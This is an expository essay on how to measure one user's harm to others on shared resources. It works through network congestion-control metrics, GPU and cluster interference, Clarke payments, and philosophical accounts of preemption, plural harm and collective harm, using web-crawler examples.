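A result of zero means the old flows lost exactly as much as they would have under equal sharing, and a positive result means they lost more. In one test, three BBR flows competed with one Cubic flow under two sets of conditions. Jain's index was 0.8 both times, but relative harm to Cubic was −0.2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Equal sharing would have left Cubic with 25 per cent of its solo speed, so it kept about 45 per cent in the first case and 5 per cent in the second.

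When C takes 60 of the 90 Mbps on the shared link, the absolute harm to A is two thirds, the same as under the absence baseline. A third user joining should reduce A's bandwidth by only a third, so the relative harm is the remaining third. This is the same 15 Mbps shortfall as under the fair-share baseline, but expressed as a third of the 45 Mbps A would have had without C instead of half of A's equal share of 30 Mbps.

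| Situation on the link | Absolute harm to A | Expected harm | Relative harm to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| C takes 60 of 90 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Link grows from 60 to 90, C takes 30 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C takes 60 of 90, counting connections instead of users | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A and B want only 20 each, C takes 60 | 1/4 | 1/3 | −1/12 |

The third row shows the earlier problem of whom to count. Ware and colleagues' formula counts flows, so C could open a hundred connections without ever scoring above zero. The formula is sound for comparing algorithms in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides how many flows there are, but it has to count users if it is to measure harm between people.

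The last row shows a different weakness. If A and B want only 20 Mbps each, equal shares of 30 would fully meet their demand. C's four connections push them down to 15, so C has plainly taken more than its share at their expense. Yet relative harm is slightly negative, because the formula subtracts an expected loss of one third, when A and B should have lost nothing. This doesn't happen in the long tests that Ware and colleagues ran, because their flows always send as much as they can. On an ordinary link, one would have to calculate expected harm from what each user wants.

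### Short bursts and slow recoveries

Most internet flows are too short to reach a steady share, so equal sharing is a poor guide to how much harm they should be allowed to do. For short flows, Ware and colleagues instead use as the baseline the harm that short flows of the old algorithm would have done. They let one long flow run for a minute until it is steady and later add short flows for ten seconds. They measure the long flow for twenty seconds from when the short flows start, because it sometimes takes a while to recover.

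In one such test, three short flows using the first version of BBR reduced the data a long Cubic flow downloaded by 53%. Three short Cubic flows reduced it by 26%, so the relative harm is 0.53 − 0.26, or 0.27. Relative harm is therefore measured against an ideal of equal shares for long flows, but against existing practice for short ones. If existing short flows already do a lot of harm to long ones, a new algorithm whose short flows do as much will have a relative harm of zero.

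The measurement period can also change the verdict. When one Cubic flow shared a 200 Mbps link with two flows using version 3 of BBR (BBRv3), Cubic averaged 22.7 Mbps over the full three minutes, but only 4.2 Mbps once the speeds had settled. An equal share would have been about 67 Mbps. A short test might therefore have understated the harm to Cubic, which was close to being starved of bandwidth.

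### What the measure found

Engineers usually test a new algorithm under a few typical conditions, which can miss those where it does the most harm. Ware and colleagues used two programs to search a large range of link speeds, delays, queue sizes and numbers of flows. One predicts harm across the range from a small sample of experiments. The other, which they built themselves, looks for the worst cases by repeatedly combining and altering the most harmful conditions it has found.

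They found that BBRv3 did much less harm than the first version in many conditions. On slow links with short delays, where the first version had harmed Cubic most, the predicted harm fell by 81 per cent. In one test with five Cubic flows and a single BBR flow, it fell from 0.68 to 0.09. On fast links with long delays, however, BBRv3 improved little on the first version, and in some tests a long Cubic flow took about as long to recover from a burst of BBRv3 as from a burst of the original.

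They also tested TCP Prague, an algorithm designed for very low delay that relies on network equipment to put its traffic in a separate queue from ordinary traffic. In long tests, the worst relative harm they found Prague doing to Cubic was 0.26, compared with 0.81 for BBR. But even with separate queues, a short burst of Cubic reduced the amount of data a long Prague flow downloaded much more than a short burst of Prague did, and the long flow was slow to regain its speed.

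The IETF now uses harm as a criterion for judging proposed algorithms, but it sets no numerical limit and weighs each case. Duke and Fairhurst tell engineers to consider whether a proposed algorithm "could result in more harm than algorithms published in previous Standards Track RFCs" (the IETF's own standards). They count added delay and lost data as harm, as well as unequal speeds, and say that a significantly negative effect on standard traffic might make a proposal suspect. BBR is still going through this process. Cardwell, Swett and Beshay (2026) describe *BBR Congestion Control Draft* as a working draft that they intend to publish as an experimental specification, and Ware and colleagues report that better coexistence with Cubic is a condition for standardizing BBRv3.

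### Aggressive newcomers and sensitive victims

A high harm score means that a flow did worse with a competitor than without one, which can happen even when the competitor does nothing unusual. *Prudentia* (Philip, Athapathu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes how much pressure a service puts on others from how readily it gives way to them. If A's video program lowers its picture quality at the first sign of delay, A may be badly affected by a neighbour who would hardly affect anyone else.

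In one study, researchers tested popular internet services in pairs and measured each against its max-min fair share, an equal split in which any capacity one service doesn't need goes to the other. The losing service got 72 per cent of its fair share on average. Some services got less than 20 per cent when competing with Mega, a file-sharing service that opens five connections at once. On a slow link, services competing with YouTube got 117 per cent of their fair share on average, even though YouTube uses BBR, an algorithm engineers have often criticized as aggressive, so judging YouTube by its algorithm alone would have been a mistake.

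Testing a service against many others can help to separate the two explanations. If nearly every service does badly against Mega, Mega is probably the cause. But some pairs fitted neither explanation, because a usually harmless service harmed one that usually did well against others. Philip and colleagues found no way to predict such pairs without testing them all. In those cases the combination causes the loss, and which of the two services should change is a separate question.

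### Finishing later than one would have alone

People who download a file usually care about when it arrives, not about its speed at each moment. Zapletal and Kuipers (2023), in *Slowdown as a Metric for Congestion Control Fairness*, therefore divide the time that a transfer took by the shortest time it could have taken with the link to itself:

slowdown = actual time / ideal time.

A slowdown of 1 means that the transfer took the ideal time, and a slowdown of 2 means that it took twice as long. If the transfer would also take the ideal time when alone, slowdown is the delay form of harm on a different scale, since harm equals 1 − 1/slowdown. Alice's delay, for instance, grew by a factor of 1.25, so the harm is 1 − 1/1.25, or 0.2 as before. But real transfers often take longer than the ideal time even when alone. Zapletal and Kuipers found that the shortest ones have a slowdown of about 2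 on an empty link, because they spend half their time setting up the connection. One should subtract that part before blaming other users.

Judging harm by completion time can reverse a verdict based on speed. Suppose two people start downloading at the same time, and each file would take 30 seconds alone. If they share the link equally, both finish after 60 seconds. If one takes three quarters of the link, that person finishes after 40 seconds. The other has only a third of their file by then, but then gets the whole link and still finishes after 60 seconds. The second person had half of an equal share for 40 seconds but lost nothing they cared about, because their download finished no later than it would have under equal sharing.

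Zapletal and Kuipers conclude that sharing is fair when no flow prolongs another unnecessarily. A flow does this if the other could have finished sooner without delaying it. Equal shares can be unfair by this standard. If a short transfer and a long one split a link equally, letting the short one go first would let it finish much sooner without delaying the long one, because the link must carry the same total amount of data before the long one finishes.

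Zapletal and Kuipers' argument depends on the second transfer speeding up as soon as the first one ends. In their experiments, BBR did this well, but Reno was often slow to use the freed capacity, so unequal shares did delay its transfers. The argument also doesn't apply to a video call, which can't make up for a frozen minute by running faster afterwards. They accept that video needs other measures.

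Some short transfers that shared a queue with one large download took up to 93 times their ideal time. Giving each flow its own queue reduced the worst slowdown to between about 3 and 5.5 times, nearly the same as when the flows ran alone. The researchers had expected giving priority to short transfers to work even better, but it made hardly any difference because most of the remaining slowdown came from the cautious way flows start. Separate queues could therefore prevent most of the harm with little loss to the download, which is a better reason to complain than the size of the slowdown alone.

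### Shared processors and AI clusters

The same comparison works for programs that share a computer. Operators often want to run several programs on one machine, since each tends to leave some parts idle. But Elvinger, Strati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* that operators seldom do this with GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, because interference between programs makes performance hard to predict.

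Interference can also slow a program through parts of the machine it hardly seems to depend on. In *Blink*, Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on a GPU while a separate program, which didn't use the GPU, compressed a large file on the same machine's ordinary processor. The model's output fell from 7,475 to 1,961 tokens (pieces of words) per second, a slowdown of 3.8 and an absolute harm of 0.74. The ordinary processor has to organize the GPU's work after every token, and the compression was crowding the model's data out of the cache, a small, fast memory that both programs use. The share of cache lookups that failed to find the data rose from 7 to 72 per cent.

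The size of the harm depended heavily on the measure used. The average wait for the first token of an answer grew from 74 milliseconds to more than 16 seconds, a harm of over 0.99, which would have made the service unusable for somebody asking short questions. Once an answer had started, the average time per token grew only from 13.0 to 14.8 milliseconds, a harm of 0.12, so the rest of a long answer would have arrived at almost its normal pace.

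Dividing the processor between the programs reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In a separate test with different traffic, Siavashi and colleagues reserved six processor cores for the model and confined the compression to the rest. The model still lost 16 per cent of its output, probably because separate cores can share a cache. An operator who divides only the cores may think everyone has a fair share even though one program is taking most of the cache. Dominant resource fairness compares users by whichever resource each uses most heavily. It can divide several resources at once, but only those the operator counts.

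Siavashi and colleagues solved the problem by making the victim less sensitive. They moved the work of managing the GPU off the CPU, after which the compression program hardly affected the model. Measured against the absence baseline, the program did serious harm before this change and almost none after it, although it behaved the same way throughout.

In clusters that train AI models, equal shares of bandwidth can slow some jobs more than others. *LEVELLER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a training job's actual progress by the progress it would have made with the network to itself. In its example, three jobs share one link. Each would take 3 seconds per round of training if it were alone, but they differ in how much of that time they spend sending data. With equal shares of bandwidth, two jobs take 6 seconds per round and the third takes 4.5, so they run at 50, 50 and 67 per cent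 of their solo pace. By changing which job goes first from moment to moment, a scheduler can bring all three to 5 seconds per round, or 60 per cent of their solo pace, which speeds up the first two jobs and slows the third.

This gives every job the same absolute harm, 0.4, compared with 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33 under equal bandwidth. The third job's owner could object that the others are benefiting from their heavier use of the network. Li and colleagues' answer is, in effect, that tenants who pay the same should get the same performance. In tests on 12 GPUs, their scheduler raised the pace of the slowest job by 57 per cent and the average pace by 6 per cent.

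Services that answer questions with a shared language model face a similar choice of what to equalize. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) applies fair sharing to the tokens that each client receives. *LLMVisor* divides the time a GPU takes to process a batch of requests among the requests in that batch. These shares add up to the whole, as do shares under the Shapley value, a general rule for dividing a total among those who jointly produce it. But a request's share of the time isn't necessarily the harm it did, which is measured by how much sooner the other requests would have finished without it.

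### Charging for the loss

The Clarke payment, named after the economist Edward Clarke, turns this question into a price. The operator asks all users what different amounts of capacity are worth to them and divides the capacity so that the total value is as high as possible. Each user then pays the loss that their presence causes the others:

payment = the most the others could have gained without this user − what they gain with this user present.

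Suppose the operator of the 90 Mbps link divides it into three blocks of 30 Mbps for the evening. A, B and C each value a first and a second block at the following amounts, and a third block at nothing.

| User | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $1 |
| B | $5 | $2 |
| C | $6 | $4 |

The best division gives each user one block, for a total value of $16. Without C, B would get a second block, and A and B together would gain $12 instead of $10, so C pays $2. Without A, C would get the spare block, which it values at $4, so A pays $4. B pays $4 for the same reason. All three get 30 Mbps and nobody does any relative harm, but A and B pay more than C because C values a second block more than B does.

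Users have no reason to exaggerate. If C claims that a second block is worth $6, the operator will give C two blocks and leave A or B with nothing. The others then gain $5 instead of $12, so C pays $7 for capacity that is really worth $10 to it. C gains $3, but would have gained $4 by reporting honestly. In general, a user's gain after paying equals the total value to everybody minus an amount the user can't influence, so each user does best when the operator maximizes the true total.

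Unlike absolute harm, the payment reflects what the lost capacity was worth, and a user who takes only what nobody else wants pays nothing. However, it measures worth by what people would pay. Suppose C is rich and wants a second film stream, while A is a student who can offer only $3 to attend an online lecture. If C offers $4, C gets the block and A misses the lecture. C pays the $3 that A offered, and the money goes to the operator.

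## When someone else would have used the resource anyway

In the variant with a fourth user, suppose the operator allows only one bulk transfer at a time and D is queued behind C. If C had stayed away, D would have taken the same 60 Mbps. A gets 15 Mbps either way, so on the counterfactual comparative account, C did not harm A. D did not harm A either, because D sent nothing. The account therefore seems to imply that nobody harmed A, even though A lost two thirds of its speed.

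### A rival who waits and a rival who joins in

This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces a loss that a waiting second cause would otherwise have produced. In overdetermination, both causes operate together and each would have been enough for the loss. Suppose the operator drops the one-at-a-time rule, and C and D run their transfers at once over four connections each. A and B have one connection each, so the link now carries ten connections at 9 Mbps. A is on a video call that needs at least 20 Mbps, and the call fails. It would also have failed with only C or only D on the link, because A would then have had 15 Mbps. Neither of them made the difference between a working call and a failed one. (This is not yet the problem of many tiny uses that do damage only in total, since here either transfer was enough.)

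Whether a case is overdetermined can depend on how one measures the loss. If A were downloading a file, C's transfer would still slow A's download by 6 Mbps, from 15 to 9, and so would D's. By the simple comparison, each transfer would then do some harm, but the two harms would add up to only 12 of the 36 Mbps that A has lost.

In Bradley's own example of preemption, a heart attack kills Batman a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the counterfactual account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. The account misses a harm here, but in the golf club case it finds one where there seems to be none. These opposite errors make it hard to repair, because a looser definition that includes C tends to include Batman's golf clubs as well. For instance, if we compare an act with any better alternative the agent had, then giving $100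 to a needy person counts as a harm because the giver could have given $200, as Immerman points out in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*.

Bradley thought the rival accounts were no better, and concluded that moral theory should do without the concept of harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes his description of the concept as "a Frankensteinian jumble". But dropping it would not settle A's complaint, because the operator would still have to decide whose transfer to slow down, and why.

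### Counting C and D together

Derek Parfit suggested that several events can harm a person together even if none of them does so alone, and Neil Feit later developed this into an account of plural harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, set out its simplest version. A group of events harms someone if and only if

1. they would have been better off if none of the events had occurred, and
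2. the same isn't true of any smaller group within it.

The second condition excludes bystanders. A's call would have worked if C's transfer, D's transfer and B's web browsing had all been absent. But it would also have worked if only the two transfers had been absent, so B's browsing isn't part of the harmful group.

When C and D both transfer, the account sensibly implies that they harmed A together. Preemption is harder because the account covers only events that actually occurred, and D's transfer didn't. The second event has to be something D did, such as joining the queue. If C hadn't transferred and D hadn't queued, A would have had 45 Mbps, but removing only one of those events would have made no difference to A's speed. So C's transfer and D's queueing harmed A together.

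That verdict treats D, who sent nothing, like C, who took 60 Mbps. A can learn from it that there was harm, but not which of them did it. Even when both causes operate, as when two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot would have been fatal, Carlson and colleagues think it more intuitive that each does harm.

Suppose three users run transfers and any two would be enough to ruin A's call. By Feit's simple definition, each pair harms A but the three together don't, because a smaller group would have sufficed. His full account therefore lets harmful groups combine into larger harmful groups, but this creates a further problem. Carlson and colleagues give the example of a man who takes two painkillers for a terrible headache. One pill would have cured it, but two also give him heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one, so each pill harms him, and by Feit's rule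 they harm him together. But if he had taken neither, he would still have the headache, so together they also benefit him. Carlson and colleagues consider it a conceptual truth that nothing can be both harmful and beneficial overall for the same person.

The contradiction comes from the rule for combining groups, so it does not affect the simple verdict on C and D. In *Over-determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities*, Petersson (2018) prefers to give up plural harm and keep the original comparison, and argues that this changes less than one might expect about wrongness and responsibility. One could then say that C did not harm A but still behaved badly.

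### Asking what C caused

C's data, not D's, crowded A's off the link. This fact matters on causal accounts, where harm depends on what an event caused rather than on what would have happened without it. In the common form that Beckers and colleagues describe, an event harms a person if it causes a state of affairs that is a harm for them. On one version, a state is a harm for someone if they would have been better off without it. C's transfer caused A to run at 15 Mbps, and A would have been better off not running at 15 Mbps, so C harmed A even though D was waiting.

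Carlson, Johansson and Risberg object that an act can cause a bad state and still be good for the person. In one of their cases, which Beckers and colleagues retell, Barney has a painful disease that two pills would cure completely. He takes only the first, which cures him partly, and without it nothing could have helped him. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg assume that if Barney hadn't been partly cured, he would have been fully cured, and so better off. Since the first pill caused the partial cure, the account implies that it harmed him, although it was the only thing that did him any good.

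Beckers and colleagues keep the appeal to causation but define it precisely. They also add a default utility, a level of well-being against which to judge the outcome. An act harms a person if it meets the first two of the following conditions, and strictly harms them if it meets all three for the same alternative act:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
2. The act, rather than some alternative act, causes this outcome rather than a better one.
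3. The outcome is no better than the one that would really have followed from the alternative act.

Their test for causation lets us change the act while holding other facts as they actually were. On the link, let c be 1 if C transfers and 0 if not, let q be 1 if D is in the queue, and let d be 1 if D transfers. Then

- d = 1 if q = 1 and c = 0, and otherwise d = 0;
- A's speed is 15 if c = 1 or d = 1, and otherwise 45.

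In fact c = 1, q = 1 and d = 0, so A gets 15 Mbps. If we change c to 0 and let everything else follow, d becomes 1 and A still gets 15, which is why the simple comparison finds no harm. But D didn't actually transfer, and if we change c to 0 while holding d at 0, A gets 45. So C's transferring rather than staying away caused A to get 15 Mbps rather than 45, and the second condition holds. If the default is an equal share of 30 Mbps, the first condition holds too, and C harmed A. The harm is also strict, because A would still have had 15 Mbps if C had stayed away, which is no worse than what A got.

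The third condition would matter if D would have taken more bandwidth, say 80 Mbps, and left A with 5. C's transfer would still harm A, but not strictly, and C could argue that it was justified because the alternative was worse. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict about a self-driving car that steers into a fence and injures its driver, when it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and injured him more severely.

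The definition gives a different result when C and D transfer at once. D's transfer is now one of the actual facts, and with it held fixed, A's call would have failed even without C's transfer. Only the two transfers together count as a cause, and C's transfer is just part of it. The definition therefore singles out C when D only waited, which plural harm failed to do. When D also transferred, it implies only that C and D harmed A together, as plural harm does.

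It also doesn't specify the default. If A's contract promised 10 Mbps and we used that as the default, C would have done no harm. Beckers and colleagues, like Richens and colleagues, see that flexibility as an advantage. They think a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in European countries where he can't. But they argue a default level of well-being works better than the default action Richens and colleagues use. If a doctor's default action is to follow clinical guidelines, a doctor who follows them can never do harm by that measure, even if the patient has a rare reaction far worse than the disease.

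### Doing nothing while a rival waits

Immerman's worse-than-nothing account works well when the only other threat to A also comes from C. C harmed A by opening four connections, even if it would otherwise have opened ten, because A would have had 45 Mbps if C had done nothing. But if D were in the queue and C did nothing, D would take the slot.

Immerman discusses a similar case, in which two gangsters from rival organizations each have orders to kill the same politician. One kills him, knowing that the other would otherwise have done it. Immerman's account implies that the killer didn't harm the politician. He admits that this may seem wrong, but compares it with pushing a pedestrian out of the path of one car and into the path of another, which kills her. He thinks the push neither harmed nor benefited her, because she would have died anyway. He also finds it strange to say that killing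 a doomed person slightly less painfully is no harm, while killing them in exactly the way they would have died is a great harm. In the link example, it would be similarly strange if C seriously harmed A by taking 60 Mbps but benefited A by taking 58, which would leave A with 16 Mbps instead of 15. On Beckers and colleagues' definition, C harms A in both cases, but strictly harms A only in the first.

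For cases with several agents, Immerman suggests asking how the victim would have fared if none of them had acted. This works when C and D both transfer, but it helps little when D only waits, because D has done nothing to A that we could remove. Immerman also leaves open whether each act in a harmful set is itself harmful, and how to apportion the harm.

In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg (2025) return to a similar case that they had earlier used against Immerman. Phil asks Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him. If Knight had ignored the question, Phil would have gone into the wrong building, where Knight's equally aggressive brother would have choked him. Immerman's account implies that Knight did Phil no harm. Johansson and Risberg still find this unconvincing, but they now accept that it isn't obviously unacceptable, since Phil was already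 on his way to the brother whatever Knight did. D's place in the queue was similarly independent of what C did, so even these critics leave some room for the view that C did A no harm.

Johansson and Risberg consider a different objection fatal. In one example, Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song. Brian would have been better off if Alexander had done nothing to him, so the account implies that the song harmed him. Users of a shared system often affect each other in more than one way at once. If C ruins A's call but also lends A some processor-hours, the account could count the loan as harm. Johansson and Risberg also reject several revised versions of the account. One version assesses only whether a person's total effect on somebody was harmful, and they reject it mainly because it no longer identifies which acts do harm. But an operator deciding whether A is better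 off sharing with C might want to know that total effect.

### Sorting the alternatives

Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, thinks the problem comes from comparing every act with whatever would have replaced it. He first divides the outcomes an agent could bring about into two groups. The first contains those close enough to the best outcome for the person affected to be worth wanting, meaning they are more like the best outcome than the worst, and the second contains the rest. An act benefits the person if its outcome is in the first group and harms them if its outcome is in the second. If the agent can't affect how well the person fares, every act is neutral.

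This handles a single agent who causes the same loss in two ways at once. In Thieme's example, Al Capone shoots a rival gangster while setting off a bomb under him. Capone cuts the rival's life short in much the same way whether he uses the gun, the bomb or both, so all three outcomes belong in the second group, and the shooting harms the rival.

Suppose C can open zero, four or ten connections, leaving A with 45, 15 or 7.5 Mbps respectively. If we judge A's welfare by speed alone, 15 is closer to 7.5 than to 45, so opening four harms A even if C would otherwise have opened ten. If C could also open just one connection, A would have 30 Mbps, which is closer to 45 than to 7.5. Opening one would therefore count as benefiting A, even though A would lose a third of its speed. Thieme accepts a similar verdict about an investor who makes a slight loss when she could have made a ruinous one. The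 verdict is harder to accept on a shared link, because newcomers could claim to benefit everyone else by not taking more.

With D in the queue, A gets 15 Mbps whether C runs its transfer or stays away. If those are C's only options, the transfer is neutral. Thieme's account covers only the choices of a single agent, and he leaves extending it to several agents for later work. He has since argued, in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* (2025), that no version of the counterfactual account deals adequately with such cases. His new account draws on grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts in virtue of which it holds. In *Actualism and Joint Harm* (2025), he also argues against holding fixed what else an agent would freely choose to do. If we didn't hold D's choice fixed either, we could compare C's transfer with a situation in which both C and D hold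 back, and the transfer would look harmful again.

### Why the problem keeps coming back

In an earlier article that Immerman quotes, Johansson and Risberg found serious flaws in all the repairs then available. They concluded that the preemption problem returns systematically, even for versions of the counterfactual account designed to avoid it. Hanna's repair, for example, compares how Phil fared with how he would have fared if Knight hadn't intended to hurt him. Immerman imagines a Knight who would then have tried to help Phil by hitting him with a baseball bat, believing that this makes people better. Phil would have been even worse off, so Hanna's account implies that the choking didn't harm him. One can add a detail to any situation chosen for the comparison that makes it bad for the victim too.

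Johansson and Risberg say this pattern suggests abandoning the counterfactual account but doesn't prove that one must. Adam Wingårdh, in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), also thinks objections from special cases have limited force. Immerman's and Thieme's proposals came after Johansson and Risberg's article, so it doesn't refute them directly. But both proposals still depend on how A would have fared in some alternative, and D's presence in the queue makes that alternative a poor baseline.

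The argument has less force against definitions that don't rely on such a comparison alone. Beckers and colleagues avoid the problem in the link example by holding fixed the fact that D sent nothing. In *Explaining Harm* (2022), Pitcovski measures an event's harm by the good and bad states it explains, and C's transfer explains A's failed call in a way that D's waiting doesn't. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg now propose their own alternative, that harm is a negative influence on well-being.

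### What C owes, and whether holding back would help

Even if C harmed A, it doesn't follow that C should pay for the whole loss, or that A would have been better off if C had held back. When C and D both transfer, their payments may not add up to A's loss. Suppose the failed call was worth $10 to A. If C and D each pay only for the difference their own transfer made, A gets nothing. If each pays for the whole loss, A gets $20. The Shapley value averages what each user adds over the possible orders of joining. Only the first to join ruins the call, and each is first in half of the orders, so C and D pay $5 each. This is a sensible way to divide the payment, but it doesn't show that each of them did half the harm.

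When D only waits, C owes more under the Clarke payment than if D weren't there, even though A would have lost the speed anyway. Suppose the slot is worth $10 to C and $8 to D, and a transfer costs A and B $3 each in lost speed. If D weren't there, C would pay $6 for the loss to A and B. With D waiting, C pays the difference between how the other three would do without C and how they do with C. Without C, D would gain $8 while A and B lost $6, so the three would be $2 better off than with no transfer. With C, they are $6 worse off. C therefore pays $8, because it keeps the slot from D.

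If D were certain to take the slot, C wouldn't help A by holding back its transfer. If there were a one-in-ten chance that D wouldn't take it, holding back would gain A an average of 3 Mbps, a tenth of the 30 at stake, and C might reasonably decide that this wasn't worth missing a deadline. But D could have reasoned the same way if it had been first in the queue, and A would have been just as slow. Hubin and Lambeth's case of a less cruel slave owner, which bears on David Gauthier's theory of bargaining, depends on a similar excuse. A would do better to ask the operator to limit the slot to 30 Mbps, since A would then have 30 Mbps whoever was using it.

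## Many small uses that harm only together

When C and D both ran transfers, either one was enough to ruin A's call. On a public website, thousands of users can slow things down even though none of them would matter alone. Suppose a site's server can answer 100 requests per second, and its readers send 40. The site also gets visits from 5,900 crawlers, programs that automatically copy web pages for search engines or AI companies. Each crawler sends only one request every 100 seconds, but together they send 59 per second. In one of the simplest models of a queue, where requests arrive at random and take varying times to answer, the average time to get a page is

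1 / (capacity − demand).

With readers alone, a page takes 1/60 of a second. With the crawlers, it takes 1/(100 − 99), or one second, which most people would notice. If a single crawler left, demand would fall only to 98.99, and a page would still take 0.99 seconds. Every crawler's owner can therefore truthfully say that removing their crawler would speed up a page by only a hundredth of a second, which no reader would notice.

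### Wrong as part of a set

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He thought a similar principle might be needed where each act's effect is too small to notice. In his example, a thousand wounded men are thirsty in the desert, and a thousand people each have a pint of water that they can pour into a cart for the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he can't notice once he has a tenth of a pint. If effects that nobody notices didn't count, the last nine hundred people would have no reason to pour in their water, although together they would greatly relieve the men's thirst.

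Parfit's principle says that each person ought to contribute if enough others will, if the men will benefit most when everyone does, and if everyone knows these facts. By the reasoning behind the last condition, a crawler's owner who doesn't know that thousands of others visit the same site doesn't act wrongly by joining them.

He also argued that harms and benefits can be real even if nobody notices them. If pain couldn't lessen by an unnoticeable amount, none of the pints from the 101st to the thousandth would lessen the men's pain. A man who drank a whole pint would then be in as much pain as one who drank a tenth of a pint, which is absurd.

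If unnoticeable harms count, one crawler on the slow server does a lot of harm. Readers request about 3.5 million pages a day, so adding a hundredth of a second to each request makes them wait about nine and a half hours in total. But it isn't obvious that harms add up like this. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, quoted in the New Statesman, asks whether a torturer who causes one victim excruciating pain does nothing worse than one who unnoticeably increases the pain of a thousand victims. Similarly, nine and a half hours of waiting may matter much less when divided among millions of page views than when one person bears it all.

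Parfit later changed his mind about sets of acts. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. He argued that only individuals make decisions and deserve blame, so each person need only do whatever has the best expected results on the available evidence. In 1984 he had already reasoned this way about voting. If one vote has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit 200 million Americans, the vote's expected benefit is twice the average benefit to one American.

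### A small chance of a large loss

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) applies this reasoning to collective harm in general. He thinks many such harms have a trigger. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens that suffer, but a few affect 25 at once, so on average each purchase affects one.

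Crawlers can trigger a loss in the same way. Suppose the charity that runs a site rents one extra server for every 1,000 crawlers that visit in a month, and each server costs $1,000 that it would otherwise have spent on its readers. A crawler's owner who has no idea how many others will visit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the difference, so

expected loss = 1/1,000 × $1,000 = $1.

If the visit is worth 20 cents to the crawler's owner, it does 80 cents more harm than good on average. Kagan would therefore condemn it, even though 999 times out of 1,000 it costs the charity nothing.

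Kagan points out that whether a crawler makes a difference depends on the total number of crawlers, not on whether it was the thousandth to arrive. If exactly 5,000 crawlers visit, the charity rents five servers, and any one of the crawlers could have saved it $1,000 by staying away. If 5,400 visit, no single crawler could have saved it money, because the charity would still have needed five servers for 5,399.

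The argument works only if there is a trigger, and the slow server doesn't seem to have one, since each crawler adds about the same hundredth of a second. Kagan replies that cases without triggers can't exist if what matters is how people feel. He imagines a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to notice. The victim says he isn't in pain when no switches are on and says he is when all of them are. His answer must change at some switch, so that switch makes a difference he can perceive. Similarly, if we asked a reader after each new crawler arrived whether the site was slow, the answer would have to change at some point.

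Julia Nefsky objects in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* that a tiny change in whatever causes a harm need not change the harm itself. For example, one more car trip might raise the sea by a trillionth of a metre without making any flood worse.

### Spare capacity

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts for the sake of argument that there are triggers, but objects that people can often tell they are nowhere near one. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning suggests that buying one shirt causes about one more to be printed, but anyone who knows Richard's sales figures can see that the expected effect is close to zero. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar buffers. Even a small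 buffer, if it is reliable, reduces the chance of triggering anything to almost nothing.

Server operators also keep buffers. If a crawler's owner knows that 5,300 to 5,500 crawlers visit the charity's site every month, the chance of exactly 6,000 visiting might be one in ten million. The expected loss is then a hundredth of a cent, and the visit is worth far more than that to the owner.

Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) that if a buffer excuses each person, it may excuse the whole group. He compares the number of people who would have to change their behaviour to get past the buffer with the number who would be willing to. Suppose the charity could give up a server only if about 400 crawlers stayed away, but only 50 owners would ever agree to keep theirs away. Those 50 would achieve nothing even together, so there is no conflict between what each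 should do and what they all should do. This is a good answer when few people are willing. But if 2,000 owners would agree, together they could save the charity at least one server, and each could still use the buffer as an excuse.

Nefsky raises a different problem, using two imaginary people. Ms Lavish drives a large car for fun nearly every Sunday, among many other extravagances. Ms Green hardly ever drives, but occasionally takes an old car to the woods to go hiking. If one of Ms Lavish's drives and one of Ms Green's produce the same emissions and pleasure, they have the same expected effects. If the chance of harm is too small to make Ms Lavish's drive wrong, all her drives are permissible. If it is large enough, Ms Green's rare trip is wrong too. Nefsky finds both results implausible and argues for an "imperfect" view, on which people must do their part but have some choice about when.

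The same problem arises if a company crawls a site every night and a student crawls it once for a thesis. Judging them by expected harm would attribute 365 times as much harm to the company in a year, but it would still make the student's single visit wrong.

Kagan's argument therefore works best when a system has little spare capacity and its users don't know how close it is to the limit. Its conclusions change with the evidence, which is awkward for a general rule of behavior but useful to someone running a server. An operator who publishes the current load lets crawlers visit when the expected loss is low. But if every crawler sees the same spare capacity and uses it at the same time, together they can overload the server.

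### Dividing a loss that doesn't add up

As with C's and D's transfers, the harms we find by removing one crawler at a time need not sum to the total loss. When exactly 5,000 crawlers visit the charity's site, each makes a difference of $1,000, so the differences sum to $5 million, although the five servers cost only $5,000. When 5,400 visit, the servers still cost $5,000, but the differences sum to zero. On the slow server, 5,900 differences of a hundredth of a second add up to about 58 seconds, but the crawlers together delay each page by less than one second. This sum is too high because the calculation treats every crawler as if it had arrived last, when the server was already almost full.

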